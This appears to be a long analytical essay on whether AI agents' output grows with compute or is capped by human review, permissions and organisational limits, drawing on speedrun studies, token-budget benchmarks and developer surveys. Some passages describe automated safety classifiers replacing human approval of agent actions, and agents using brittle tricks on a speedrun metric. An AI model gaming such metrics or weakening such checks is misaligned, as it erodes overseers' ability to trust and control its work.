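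Dividing a firm's agent bill by the value of the work gives the elasticity only if the firm can buy as much agent labour as it wants. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on agents and gets $5 million of value. Scarce chips or a budget cap keep it from spending more, though another dollar would still bring in $3. The ratio is 0.2, but the elasticity is 0.6. A bill that is low relative to the value of the work can therefore mean either that more agent labour would add little or that the firm can't buy more.

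### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR published an attempt to measure how quickly returns fall on a real problem. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a human with the same budget below that point, and less above it.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set score as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants may change almost anything about the training method. From May 2024 to April 2026 they set 82 records, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

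To estimate what a person would charge for further progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records METR could check. It settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

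That figure is probably too low, because METR doesn't count about 500 additional hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for the six records.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and up to five days. Each run cost roughly $10,000, including tokens and the chip time for experiments (METR gives both "more than \$10K" and "up to \$10,000").

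Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were faster only by chance. METR therefore re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. None of the improvements from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 remained after the re-runs, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. At METR's rate, people would have produced those gains for about $3,750 and $2,500, much less than the runs cost.

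Some of the surviving gains were of doubtful use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The maintainer liked how GPT-5.5 reworked the program's data loading but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score.

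Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, because the agents had all 32 chips available throughout and ran more tests than they needed. A better harness would produce the same gains for less money, but METR doubts it would raise the largest gain or change the horizons much, since the agents' curves are already fairly flat where they meet the human line.

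The assumed cost of human work matters much more:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is more than METR planned to spend on a run. If the uncounted 500 hours are typical, the true horizons lie between the last two rows.

The study is good evidence that returns fell, but weaker evidence that agents hit a ceiling. The two oldest models stopped improving early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by a roughly similar amount with each doubling. This is still a poor return. If each doubling adds 0.2 percentage points, going from $10,000 to $20,000 takes an agent from 1.5% to 1.7%, while a person would add about 4 points for the same money.

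Easy ideas may also yield more progress than the "low-hanging fruit" metaphor suggests. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how hard the idea behind each one was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, compared with 31 times for all the ideas together. Many of the shallow and moderate ideas came from published research, so other people had already done the hard thinking. AI agents shared the credit for four records, all based on shallow or moderate ideas, but METR found these similar to recent human records and considered four too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower.

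### Agents in parallel

A firm can also run many agents at once on the same problem. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that a large group of agents can finish many problems sooner, but that its ability to solve harder problems rises only a little with each agent added and may stop rising altogether. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide up the work.

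If ten agents working together finish a job three times as fast as one, they use 3.3 times as much agent time, and so more compute. A firm with ten jobs waiting would complete more by giving each agent a separate job. Running agents in parallel on one job makes sense when the deadline matters, or when later work can't start until the job is done.

Naam's charts compare the gains seen in experiments with those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, first at 100 agents and then at a billion. The comparison at 100 is informative. The one at a billion depends almost entirely on which curve Naam chooses, because a billion is ten million times as many. Like Naam's second chart, the table below counts the gain from going from one agent to ten as one unit:

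| Shape of the curve | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| No gain after ten agents | 1 | 1 |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 2 | 9 |
| Power law with elasticity 0.2 | 2.6 | 106 |
| Power law with elasticity 0.5 | 4.2 | about 14,600 |

Noisy experiments could easily fail to distinguish a gain of 2 from a gain of 2.6, but the corresponding curves differ by a factor of about 12 at a billion agents. The choice of unit also hides how much the first ten agents helped, because every curve starts with a gain of one. Naam admits to having less experimental data than the argument needs and expects to revise the argument. The existing data are still evidence against forecasts that assume large gains from parallel agents, since those forecasts already look too high at 100 agents.

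At least one striking case points the other way. Noah Smith, who published the essay, notes in his introduction that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A swarm evidently can solve a very hard problem, but finding out how much its size contributed would require giving the same problem to a smaller group of the same agents.

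### Newer models and longer runs

METR's study covers six models on one problem, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study omits Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect tested all three on a related contest to reach the target score in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, each run on eight H200 chips without internet access. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

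Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5, one of METR's best two models, closed 8% in about a day. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* also lists what each model had achieved after 24 hours. Because every run had the same number of chips, a run that lasted twice as long had twice the chip time, so the two results give a rough elasticity:

| Model | Steps saved after 24 hours | Steps saved by the end | Length of run | Implied elasticity |
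|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 days | 0.32 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 days | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 days | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 days | 0.36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 170 | 185 | 2.0 days | 0.12 |

At an elasticity of 0.32, doubling the chip time raises the number of steps saved by about 25%, far less than a proportional increase, though Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week. The estimates are rough because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect generally continued only the most promising run for each model. Opus 4.8's figure is high largely because it made slow progress on the first day.

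These results don't overturn METR's, because the starting points were very different. METR's agents started from the best result so far in a contest that people had worked on for almost two years and to which other agents had already contributed. Prime Intellect's agents started well short of a record that people had already reached, so they had more improvements left to find. Prime Intellect also found that no run produced a fundamentally new method, as one would expect if even the best agents were still finding the easy improvements.

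When agents start near the frontier, progress can take a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in May in which two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours and 10,000 trial runs. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930, or 2% fewer.

METR's horizons are also weak evidence of how well people and agents work together. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. An agent that stalls on its own may still be useful to someone who can tell it what to try next. But that kind of gain depends on people directing the agent, so it gives little support to the claim that headcount will stop mattering.

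Some evidence from inside AI companies looks less like a stall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with no sign of diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's models were improving throughout. Even if each model had run out of improvements it could make, the company would still have sped up as long as the next model arrived soon enough.

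Easy improvements may also be enough to keep AI research moving quickly. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at. Much of AI's progress in mathematics has come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. If Patel is right, agents may be able to make a large share of the improvements in AI research, and that share could grow quickly as models improve.

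### One hard problem and many ordinary ones

All the speedrun results come from repeated work on a single problem. Most firms have many problems, few of which have had dozens of experts competing to solve them. Suppose a firm has 100 programs that nobody has ever tried to speed up, each like the apple tree in the earlier example. With $10,000 it can give ten of them a $1,000 agent run, and with $20,000 it can do twenty, for twice the gain. Once the firm has spent $100,000 to give every program a run, spending another $100,000 on second runs would add only 14% to the total gain. The elasticity of the firm's gain with respect to spending is 1 until it runs out of untried programs, then about 0.2.

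Some work never runs out in this way. Cunningham and Shetty note that workers in many economic models face a fresh set of tasks each period, whereas in their own model every improvement uses up part of a fixed stock. Invoice processing fits the first description, because processing this month's invoices doesn't reduce next month's. The number of invoices a firm has each month still limits how much agents can do, but the invoices don't get harder as agents process more of them.

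If Cunningham is right that agents either do a job cheaply or can't do it at all, extra compute will add little to a whole firm's output once agents are doing every job they can. How soon that happens depends on how many such jobs the firm has, which we can't learn by running an agent on the speedrun for another week.

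## The case that people, access and permissions set the limit

A firm can have thousands of jobs that agents do well and still gain little from more chips. Agents produce drafts and actions, such as a proposed code change or a payment ready to send. Before these count as output, someone has to choose the job, give the agent access to the right systems, approve the risky steps and check the result. If people must do all of this, a firm that doubles its agents without hiring anyone may only get more drafts waiting for review.

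### An hour of review

Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours, and agents can now do all of it except an hour of checking. In a 40-hour week, the engineer used to complete four jobs and can now complete at most 40. Even unlimited agents can therefore raise output per engineer at most tenfold.

Extra chips stop helping quite suddenly in this example. If the firm has enough chips to draft 20 jobs a week for each engineer, it completes 22 per engineer, because each has time to do two more by hand. Doubling the chips raises that to 40. Doubling them again adds nothing, but doubling the number of engineers after that would double output. The elasticity of output to compute is about 0.9 for the first doubling and 0 for the second.

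The limit also depends on how good the agents are. If a third of drafts fail the check and go back for another attempt, each finished job takes an hour and a half of review on average, and the limit drops to 6.7-fold. If the agents supply tests and explanations that let the engineer check a job in six minutes, the limit rises to a hundredfold. The argument therefore doesn't imply a particular ceiling. The limit depends on how much human time each job still needs, and running more copies of the same agent doesn't reduce that by itself.

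### Compute and staff as complements

People and compute can usually replace each other to some extent. A firm that is short of reviewers can have agents run more tests, and a firm that is short of chips can have people write more of the code. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another as their relative prices change. It is 0 if the firm must use them in fixed proportions, and 1 in a Cobb–Douglas function. It is infinite in Restrepo's long run, where an hour of human work is always worth the same amount of compute. When it is below 1, adding one input without the other can raise output only up to a limit.

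With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on compute C and staff L, output is

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/L)

If C and L both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling compute alone raises output to 2 / (1/2 + 1), or 1.33. If compute keeps growing while L stays at 1, 1/C shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so adding compute alone can never more than double output.

| Compute, with staff fixed | Output | Gain from the last doubling | Elasticity of output to compute | Elasticity of output to staff |
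|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last column shows the opposite of what forecasters of a compute-driven workforce expect. As this firm buys chips, its output depends more on headcount, because it is short of staff. Whether real firms behave this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, whose value the example assumes.

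### Jones's model of AI in research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research. Jones divides a research project into many tasks, some of which machines do and some of which people do. The rate of progress is proportional to

[average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

where r is the amount of work done on a task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a great deal of work on one task can make up for very little on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the neglected tasks count for most. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to the value of 0.5 used above.

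Besides θ, the results depend on the share of tasks that machines do and on how productive machines are at those tasks. The laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

Jones considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines. With θ at −1, even infinite productivity at the tasks machines already do would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. Progress would rise 1.5-fold because those tasks would no longer slow the work, and another 1.5-fold because the laboratory could spend its old machine budget on people. A laboratory that can't hire would get only the first gain. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because microscopes and particle accelerators do the rest, the 2.25-fold limit falls to 1.44-fold.

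Progress can speed up far more if AI takes over tasks that people now do. The middle column below uses Jones's formula for infinitely productive machines. The last column applies the same model to a laboratory that keeps its headcount fixed and moves its staff to the remaining tasks.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up | Maximum speed-up with headcount fixed |
|---|---|---|
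| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 150 times |

The limit rises so steeply because people who give up nine-tenths of their tasks can put ten times the effort into each remaining one. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, and finds that it must take over roughly half of the human tasks to do this, however intelligent it is. Restrepo's opposing result describes the end of this process, when computers can do every bottleneck task and the limit disappears.

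Jones cites estimates of how strong bottlenecks are in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which put θ at about −1 in the median field. Those estimates come from differences among the people on research teams, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also gives an example from economics, where a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks in fields that depend on slow experiments or scarce data, but a weaker reason to expect them in pure mathematics and software design, where Jones says thinking makes up nearly all of the tasks and a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously.

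### Agents and experiments compete for chips

Agents that do AI research share a company's chips with the experiments they design. In METR's speedrun study, experiments made up most of the cost. If ideas can't substitute for experiments, a company that adds agents without running more experiments will soon have more ideas than it can test.

Researchers have tried to estimate how far compute can substitute for people at AI companies, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period relative to the wages of the companies' researchers, and the estimate depends on how much the companies increased compute per researcher in response. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 if compute per researcher rises by more than 1% when the price of compute relative to wages falls by 1%.

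One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in two ways. Measuring compute in operations gave an elasticity of 2.6, which would make it easy to replace researchers with compute. Counting how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.1. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though the price of an operation fell. Theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

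The researchers prefer the version based on experiments and think it makes a compute bottleneck more likely, though not by a huge amount. Both numbers deserve little confidence, because the data cover only four companies and the headcounts include staff who do no research. To divide compute between research and training, the researchers applied a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

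Even if ideas and experiments are strong complements, research output could scale with compute. Suppose agents do all the research labour and the elasticity of substitution between agents and experiments is 0.5. If better software lets a company run twice as many agents but no more experiments, research effort rises by 33%, as in the earlier example. If the company doubles its chips, it can double both agents and experiments, and research effort doubles. A shortage of experiments is therefore mainly an objection to forecasts in which AI research accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. It applies to a growing stock only if each experiment also gets bigger, so that twice as many chips can run no more experiments than before. Where people still choose what to study, staff are a third input, and their number again limits how much extra chips can add.

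### A randomised study of 13 models

People can also limit the quality of the work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, which differed in release date and training compute. The tasks, which included revising a financial report and analysing a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if the grade was 5 or more.

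On analysis and writing tasks, access to any AI model raised people's average grade from 3.52 to 4.34. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. Their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who used the models averaged about 4.35 regardless of how much compute had been used to train their model. That was higher than the weaker models scored alone, but well below the strongest.

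The bonus gave these participants a good reason to do better, and anyone who submitted the best model's answer unchanged would probably have earned it. Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard, and that they can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work. Either way, involving a person can limit quality even when no rule requires it. The result also suggests that a firm could get better work on tasks like these by using the model's answer unchanged, so the limit would last only as long as the firm kept people involved in the same way.

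The study provides limited evidence about agents. Participants used models without tools in a chat window, and the quality comparison leaves out tasks that required several steps in other software. With about 500 people spread over 13 models and a control group, each model had only a few dozen users, so a modest rise in quality could have gone unnoticed. Each year of progress in the models did cut the time per task by about 8%, so output per hour rose even though quality did not. The study also does not show what happens when a firm runs more copies of one model, because Merali varied training compute.

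### How often people let agents act

Permissions affect output separately from staff and chips. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can freely edit files in the user's project, but the user must confirm every computation before it starts. If a laboratory doubled the compute behind its agents, they could edit twice as many files, but the number of computations would still depend on how often someone was available to confirm them.

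An agent can spend much of its time waiting for answers. If it works for ten minutes between requests and waits five minutes for each reply, it is idle a third of the time. A user can make up for this by running several agents at once, but only until requests arrive faster than the user can answer them.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Permission requests therefore seem to limit output mainly by interrupting work, whereas people reviewing a plan often change what the agent will do.

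People also let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. The study notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people changing an inconvenient default, since Claude Code at the time asked users to approve every action.

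The same study contains better evidence that permissions limited what agents did. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump at each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already work more independently than their users let them.

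*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Two firms with the same chips and models could therefore get different amounts of work out of them. When developers stepped in, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), and only 34% mentioned a risky command. This fits Anthropic's figures on plans and suggests that giving direction takes more human judgement than granting permission.

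Some permissions may stay restricted even as users gain experience with agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 57% were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker. But 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. The requests were hypothetical, the respondents were volunteers, and people often end up allowing things they once ruled out. If respondents hold to these limits, an agent's work in accounting or system administration will stay limited long after developers have stopped reading routine requests.

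### What delays agents inside organisations

An individual developer can switch off the permission checks in a few seconds, but an organisation usually takes much longer. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Four of the companies had experimental agents that did more than anything they used in production. One had built a group of agents to assess safety risks. Its engineers were unable to deploy the system because safety work required them to document the limits of a tool's behaviour, and they could not do that for a system that might answer the same question differently each time.

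Every company that had made agents responsible for specific tasks still required a person to verify the work, and one company in a safety-regulated industry required two people for each code review. In the earlier example, a second reviewer would cut the maximum gain from tenfold to fivefold.

Restrictions on access can also force a company to use a worse model. Some of the companies could not send confidential data to an outside provider, so they ran models on their own machines that were smaller and less capable than those in the cloud. One practitioner thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". More chips would help these companies run larger models in-house, but wouldn't give them access to a leading model offered only through the cloud.

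*The Deployment Wall* (2026) gives a longer list of obstacles, including scattered data, rules about who may see what, security reviews, a lack of auditing and the cost of maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that medical systems which match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors.

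Firms may also choose to limit how much agents do without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Many builders had deliberately given up some capability to keep the system reliable. They answered between July and October 2025, when agents were much weaker, so their answers may reflect early caution rather than a lasting limit.

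Only some of these delays support the view that people and permissions set the limit. The companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied also found that agents did badly on in-house programming languages and internal documents. Some of that comes from missing access, but some comes from a weakness in the models that better ones could fix without anyone changing a rule.

### If agents take over the checking

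One objection is that agents can do more and more of the checking. If they took over 80% of the hour of review in the first example, the engineer would spend 12 minutes on each job and the maximum gain would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. If they took over all of it, human review would no longer limit output. Jones similarly notes in a footnote that AI systems that can verify their own work could take on a larger share of research tasks.

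Automated checks are already replacing human approval for routine permissions. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A separate AI system now checks each action and blocks any that it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, because mistakes in the test environment had no real consequences. Even so, a firm probably loses little protection when it replaces this kind of approval with an automated check.

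Anthropic also reports that teams using automated approval submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that usually go to a colleague for review. If the change of permissions caused this, the firm gained substantially without buying more chips. But the keenest users may have adopted automated approval first, and a pull request is still a draft. If the same colleagues have to review 25% more of them, the delay has only moved from approving the agent's actions to reviewing its code.

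Checking whether the work is right is harder to hand over to AI than approving individual commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write, but only 12% said they relied on another AI tool to review it. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A fall in review time per job therefore doesn't by itself show that the human limit is easing, since it can happen because agents check the work well or because tired people stop reading it.

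To tell whether agents have taken over checking or the firm has lowered its standard, a firm would need to record the human time spent on each completed job and the mistakes found later. If review time fell from an hour to six minutes and later mistakes per job stayed the same, agents would have taken over most of the checking. If mistakes rose, the firm would have lowered its standard, and some of the extra jobs wouldn't count as output. Records of how often people step in while agents work, such as OpenAI's, also need to be compared with later mistakes.

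Wider permissions should have observable effects. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to restrict, observe or undo an agent's actions. If trust grows as agents meet those conditions, fewer people should say in later surveys that they would never let an agent touch sensitive data, and safety-regulated companies should start to accept one human reviewer where they now require two. A firm that doubled its chips but not its staff should then complete close to twice as much work, without a growing backlog of unchecked drafts.

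## What experiments show when agents get more compute

The most direct way to measure how output responds to compute is to use the same model throughout and let it run longer, attempt the same task many times, or work in a team with copies of itself. Researchers have done all three on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks come ready to start, and most include an automatic check of the answer, so nobody has to find the work, grant access to it or review it. The results therefore show only what agents can do with compute when people and permissions don't limit them.

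### Longer runs by one agent

The broadest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, raising the budget to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

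These appear to be relative gains, not percentage points. In AISI's technical paper on the experiments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), exam scores rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so the last part of that token increase can't have added 22 points. A tenfold increase in budget is 3.3 doublings, so a relative gain of 25% is about 7% per doubling, or an elasticity of 0.1.

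McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each agent could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half the runs the software showed it whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded the maximum that other evaluators typically allow.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Usual maximum (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
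|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

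The small software gains here are consistent with the 25% above, because most of the improvement on those benchmarks comes before the usual maximum. Scores on FrontierMath improved far more, though the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference to scores.

AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Consistent with this, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive security work. An agent can usually tell when it has broken into a system, but it may not know what it has missed when investigating an attack.

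Agents can also stop making progress long before their tokens run out. On SWE-Bench Pro, when agents knew whether each answer was right, about 99% of the failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 1% used up the token budget. On Terminal-Bench, nearly 40% of the failed runs used up the budget, so more tokens had a better chance of helping. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because different software might have pushed the agents towards new approaches.

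Their scoring is also generous because it counts a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the agent received no indication of which one it was. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell furthest on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A firm that couldn't recognise the good answer would get the lower score.

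Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why benchmark scores rise smoothly with the token budget even though success on individual tasks does not. A model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a particular task, so extra budget barely helps with that task until the total reaches this threshold, and barely helps beyond it. Thresholds vary widely across a benchmark's tasks, so each doubling of the budget brings more of them within reach. Jorgensen and colleagues find that the success rate rises by about the same number of points with each doubling.

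Newer models can benefit from larger budgets. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models of the time levelled off far below their token limits. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely changed one unnamed model's results on Cybench. But AISI found that models released since about November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on cyber tasks. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite needed at least 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' main tests end with models from March 2026, so the best models now available may gain more from long runs than the table suggests.

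### A longer horizon is not the same as more output

AISI measured time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. This 20-fold increase in tokens is 4.3 doublings, so the horizon grew on average about 1.57-fold per doubling.

The growth rate of 57% per doubling is far higher than the 7% on software tasks, but it measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how much work it gets done. Suppose a firm has 50 million tokens and every run uses its full budget. The firm can attempt 20 two-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens each and complete 16 of them, which would have taken people 32 hours. Or it can spend all the tokens on one 14-hour task with an 80% chance of success, which saves 11 hours of human work on average. The longer task is seven times the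 length of each short one, but the firm gets only about a third as much work done with the same tokens.

That comparison is somewhat biased against the longer task, because agents stop when they succeed and many runs use less than their full budget. The firm may also need the 14-hour task done, and 16 short tasks would not replace it. But if the firm has only two-hour tasks, it gains little from the longer horizon.

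A longer task also takes an agent more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from the case where an agent needs more tokens for each unit of work. At first, an agent's token use rises roughly in proportion to the size of the task, and its cost stays a constant fraction of a person's. Past some length, performance levels off and each further improvement takes more and more compute. An agent's time horizon can rise in either case, but the cost of an hour's worth of work rises only when the agent needs more tokens per unit of work.

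The rate of 1.57 is also an average over one range of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

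### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI tried to measure how the compute needed for a task rises with the task's length. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed and plotted that number against the time a skilled person would take. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In its examples, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a human a minute, millions on an hour of work and billions on a week.

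These statements don't fit together. If tokens rise with human time raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0, a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times the tokens. In the examples it needs about a thousand times as many. The exponent could instead apply to tokens, so that human time rises with tokens raised to that power, but this only narrows the gap:

| Interpretation | Tokens for an hour-long task, relative to a one-minute task |
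|---|---|
| Exponent applies to human time | 18 to 60 times |
| Exponent applies to tokens | 60 to 350 times |
| AISI's examples | about 1,000 times |

The exponent most likely applies to human time, because AISI describes compute as rising "in proportion" to human time and its chart plots tokens against human time. The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues can't confirm this, because it doesn't fit tokens to human time, and AISI describes the work behind the exponent as forthcoming. If the exponent does apply to human time, the examples rise more steeply than the fit, perhaps because they describe ordinary runs while the fit uses the runs that used the fewest tokens.

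Another AISI result supports this interpretation. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. If token use really rose from millions for an hour of work to billions for a 40-hour week, a 20-hour task would need hundreds of millions. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly finds that the tokens needed per correct answer rise less than proportionally with the time that strong human solvers take.

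Ordinary runs may well use compute less efficiently. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measured the tokens that 27 models used on 191 tasks and found that token use grew faster than the number of rounds (calls to the model). A likely reason is that an agent usually rereads the growing record of its earlier work in each round.

The difference matters for giving agents longer jobs. With an exponent of 0.7 on human time, an hour-long task yields over three times as much work per token as a one-minute task, but in AISI's examples it yields only about a seventeenth as much as the one-minute task.

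### The pace of progress depends on the budget

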